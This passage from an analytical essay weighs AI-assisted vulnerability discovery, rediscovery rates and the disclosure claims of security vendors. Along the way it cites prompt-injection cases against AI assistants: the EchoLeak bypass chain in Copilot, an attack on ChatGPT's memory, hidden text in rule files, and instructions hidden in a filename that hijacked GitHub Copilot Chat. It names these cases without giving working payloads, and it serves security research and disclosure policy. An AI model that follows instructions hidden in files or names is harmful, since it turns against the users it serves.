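Public records show the same imbalance on a larger scale. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 CVE records and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more became several times as frequent. The time from report to fix did not noticeably change. An extra report therefore joins a longer queue and may delay the fix for a more serious flaw. The PostgreSQL database project released its yearly version two months late in 2026, which Willison attributes mainly to the large number of AI-assisted reports.

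Publication may also be becoming more dangerous. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw strangers' software probing his website for a flaw about ten minutes after developers had shared a patch for discussion. But Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack across all their records. Madhavapeddy saw only an attempted attack, and a few alarming cases can occur without changing the average.

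AI-assisted search also reduces the credit due for earlier discoveries. Someone who reported an old, well-hidden flaw in 2024 might once have claimed to have found it 17 years sooner than anyone else would have. If a model would have found the same flaw in 2026, they found it only two years sooner.

These lessons apply most directly to the ordinary code in AI products, such as agent-building tools, model servers and the path check in Anthropic's filesystem server. Much of this code is public, and a model can read it just as it reads PHP. Prompt injection in a hosted assistant is harder to search for because outsiders cannot read the assistant's code, an attack may work only some of the time, and the maker can change the product overnight. Automated testing may well speed up that search too, but the PHP and Glasswing results are not evidence that it has. They also do not show who will think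 of the next new class of flaw.

### What vendors can say in reply

Vendors can fairly answer that duplicates are most common among easy flaws, while their full-time staff find difficult ones that others would miss for years. Aim Security's team spent about three months on Copilot before finding the chain of bypasses that made up EchoLeak, and nobody else has publicly claimed to have found the same chain. Someone testing products in the evenings would have trouble matching that effort.

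The rediscovery studies give this argument some support. RAND studied flaws found by a professional research group, and others rediscovered them less often than the flaws in Herr and colleagues' data, although the two studies used different methods. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, told Herr's team that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. If the most severe flaws are also the hardest to find, others will take longer to rediscover flaws found through skilled and patient work.

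But vendors also publish many easy findings, which the argument does not cover. Vendors are also not the only source of difficult findings, since Rehberger worked out the attack on ChatGPT's memory without a research department. The lack of a second claim to EchoLeak is weak evidence that nobody else found it, because duplicate findings rarely become public.

Vendors can also argue that a report achieves nothing if the maker ignores it, and that their publicity gets flaws fixed. The model can account for this by assuming, for example, that a maker acts on only one report in six. A flaw that others report six times a year will then wait a year for a fix instead of two months, so a vendor whose publicity gets it fixed immediately gives users ten more months of protection than if the maker acted on every report. Something like this may have happened when GitHub added its warning about hidden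 text after Pillar Security published its research on rule files.

Publicity does not always lead to a fix, even from a large vendor. Tenable found that instructions hidden in a file's name could hijack GitHub's Copilot Chat, and it contacted GitHub in July 2025. GitHub decided that an existing feature that asks users whether they trust a project was enough protection. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* therefore says that "a solution will not be released".
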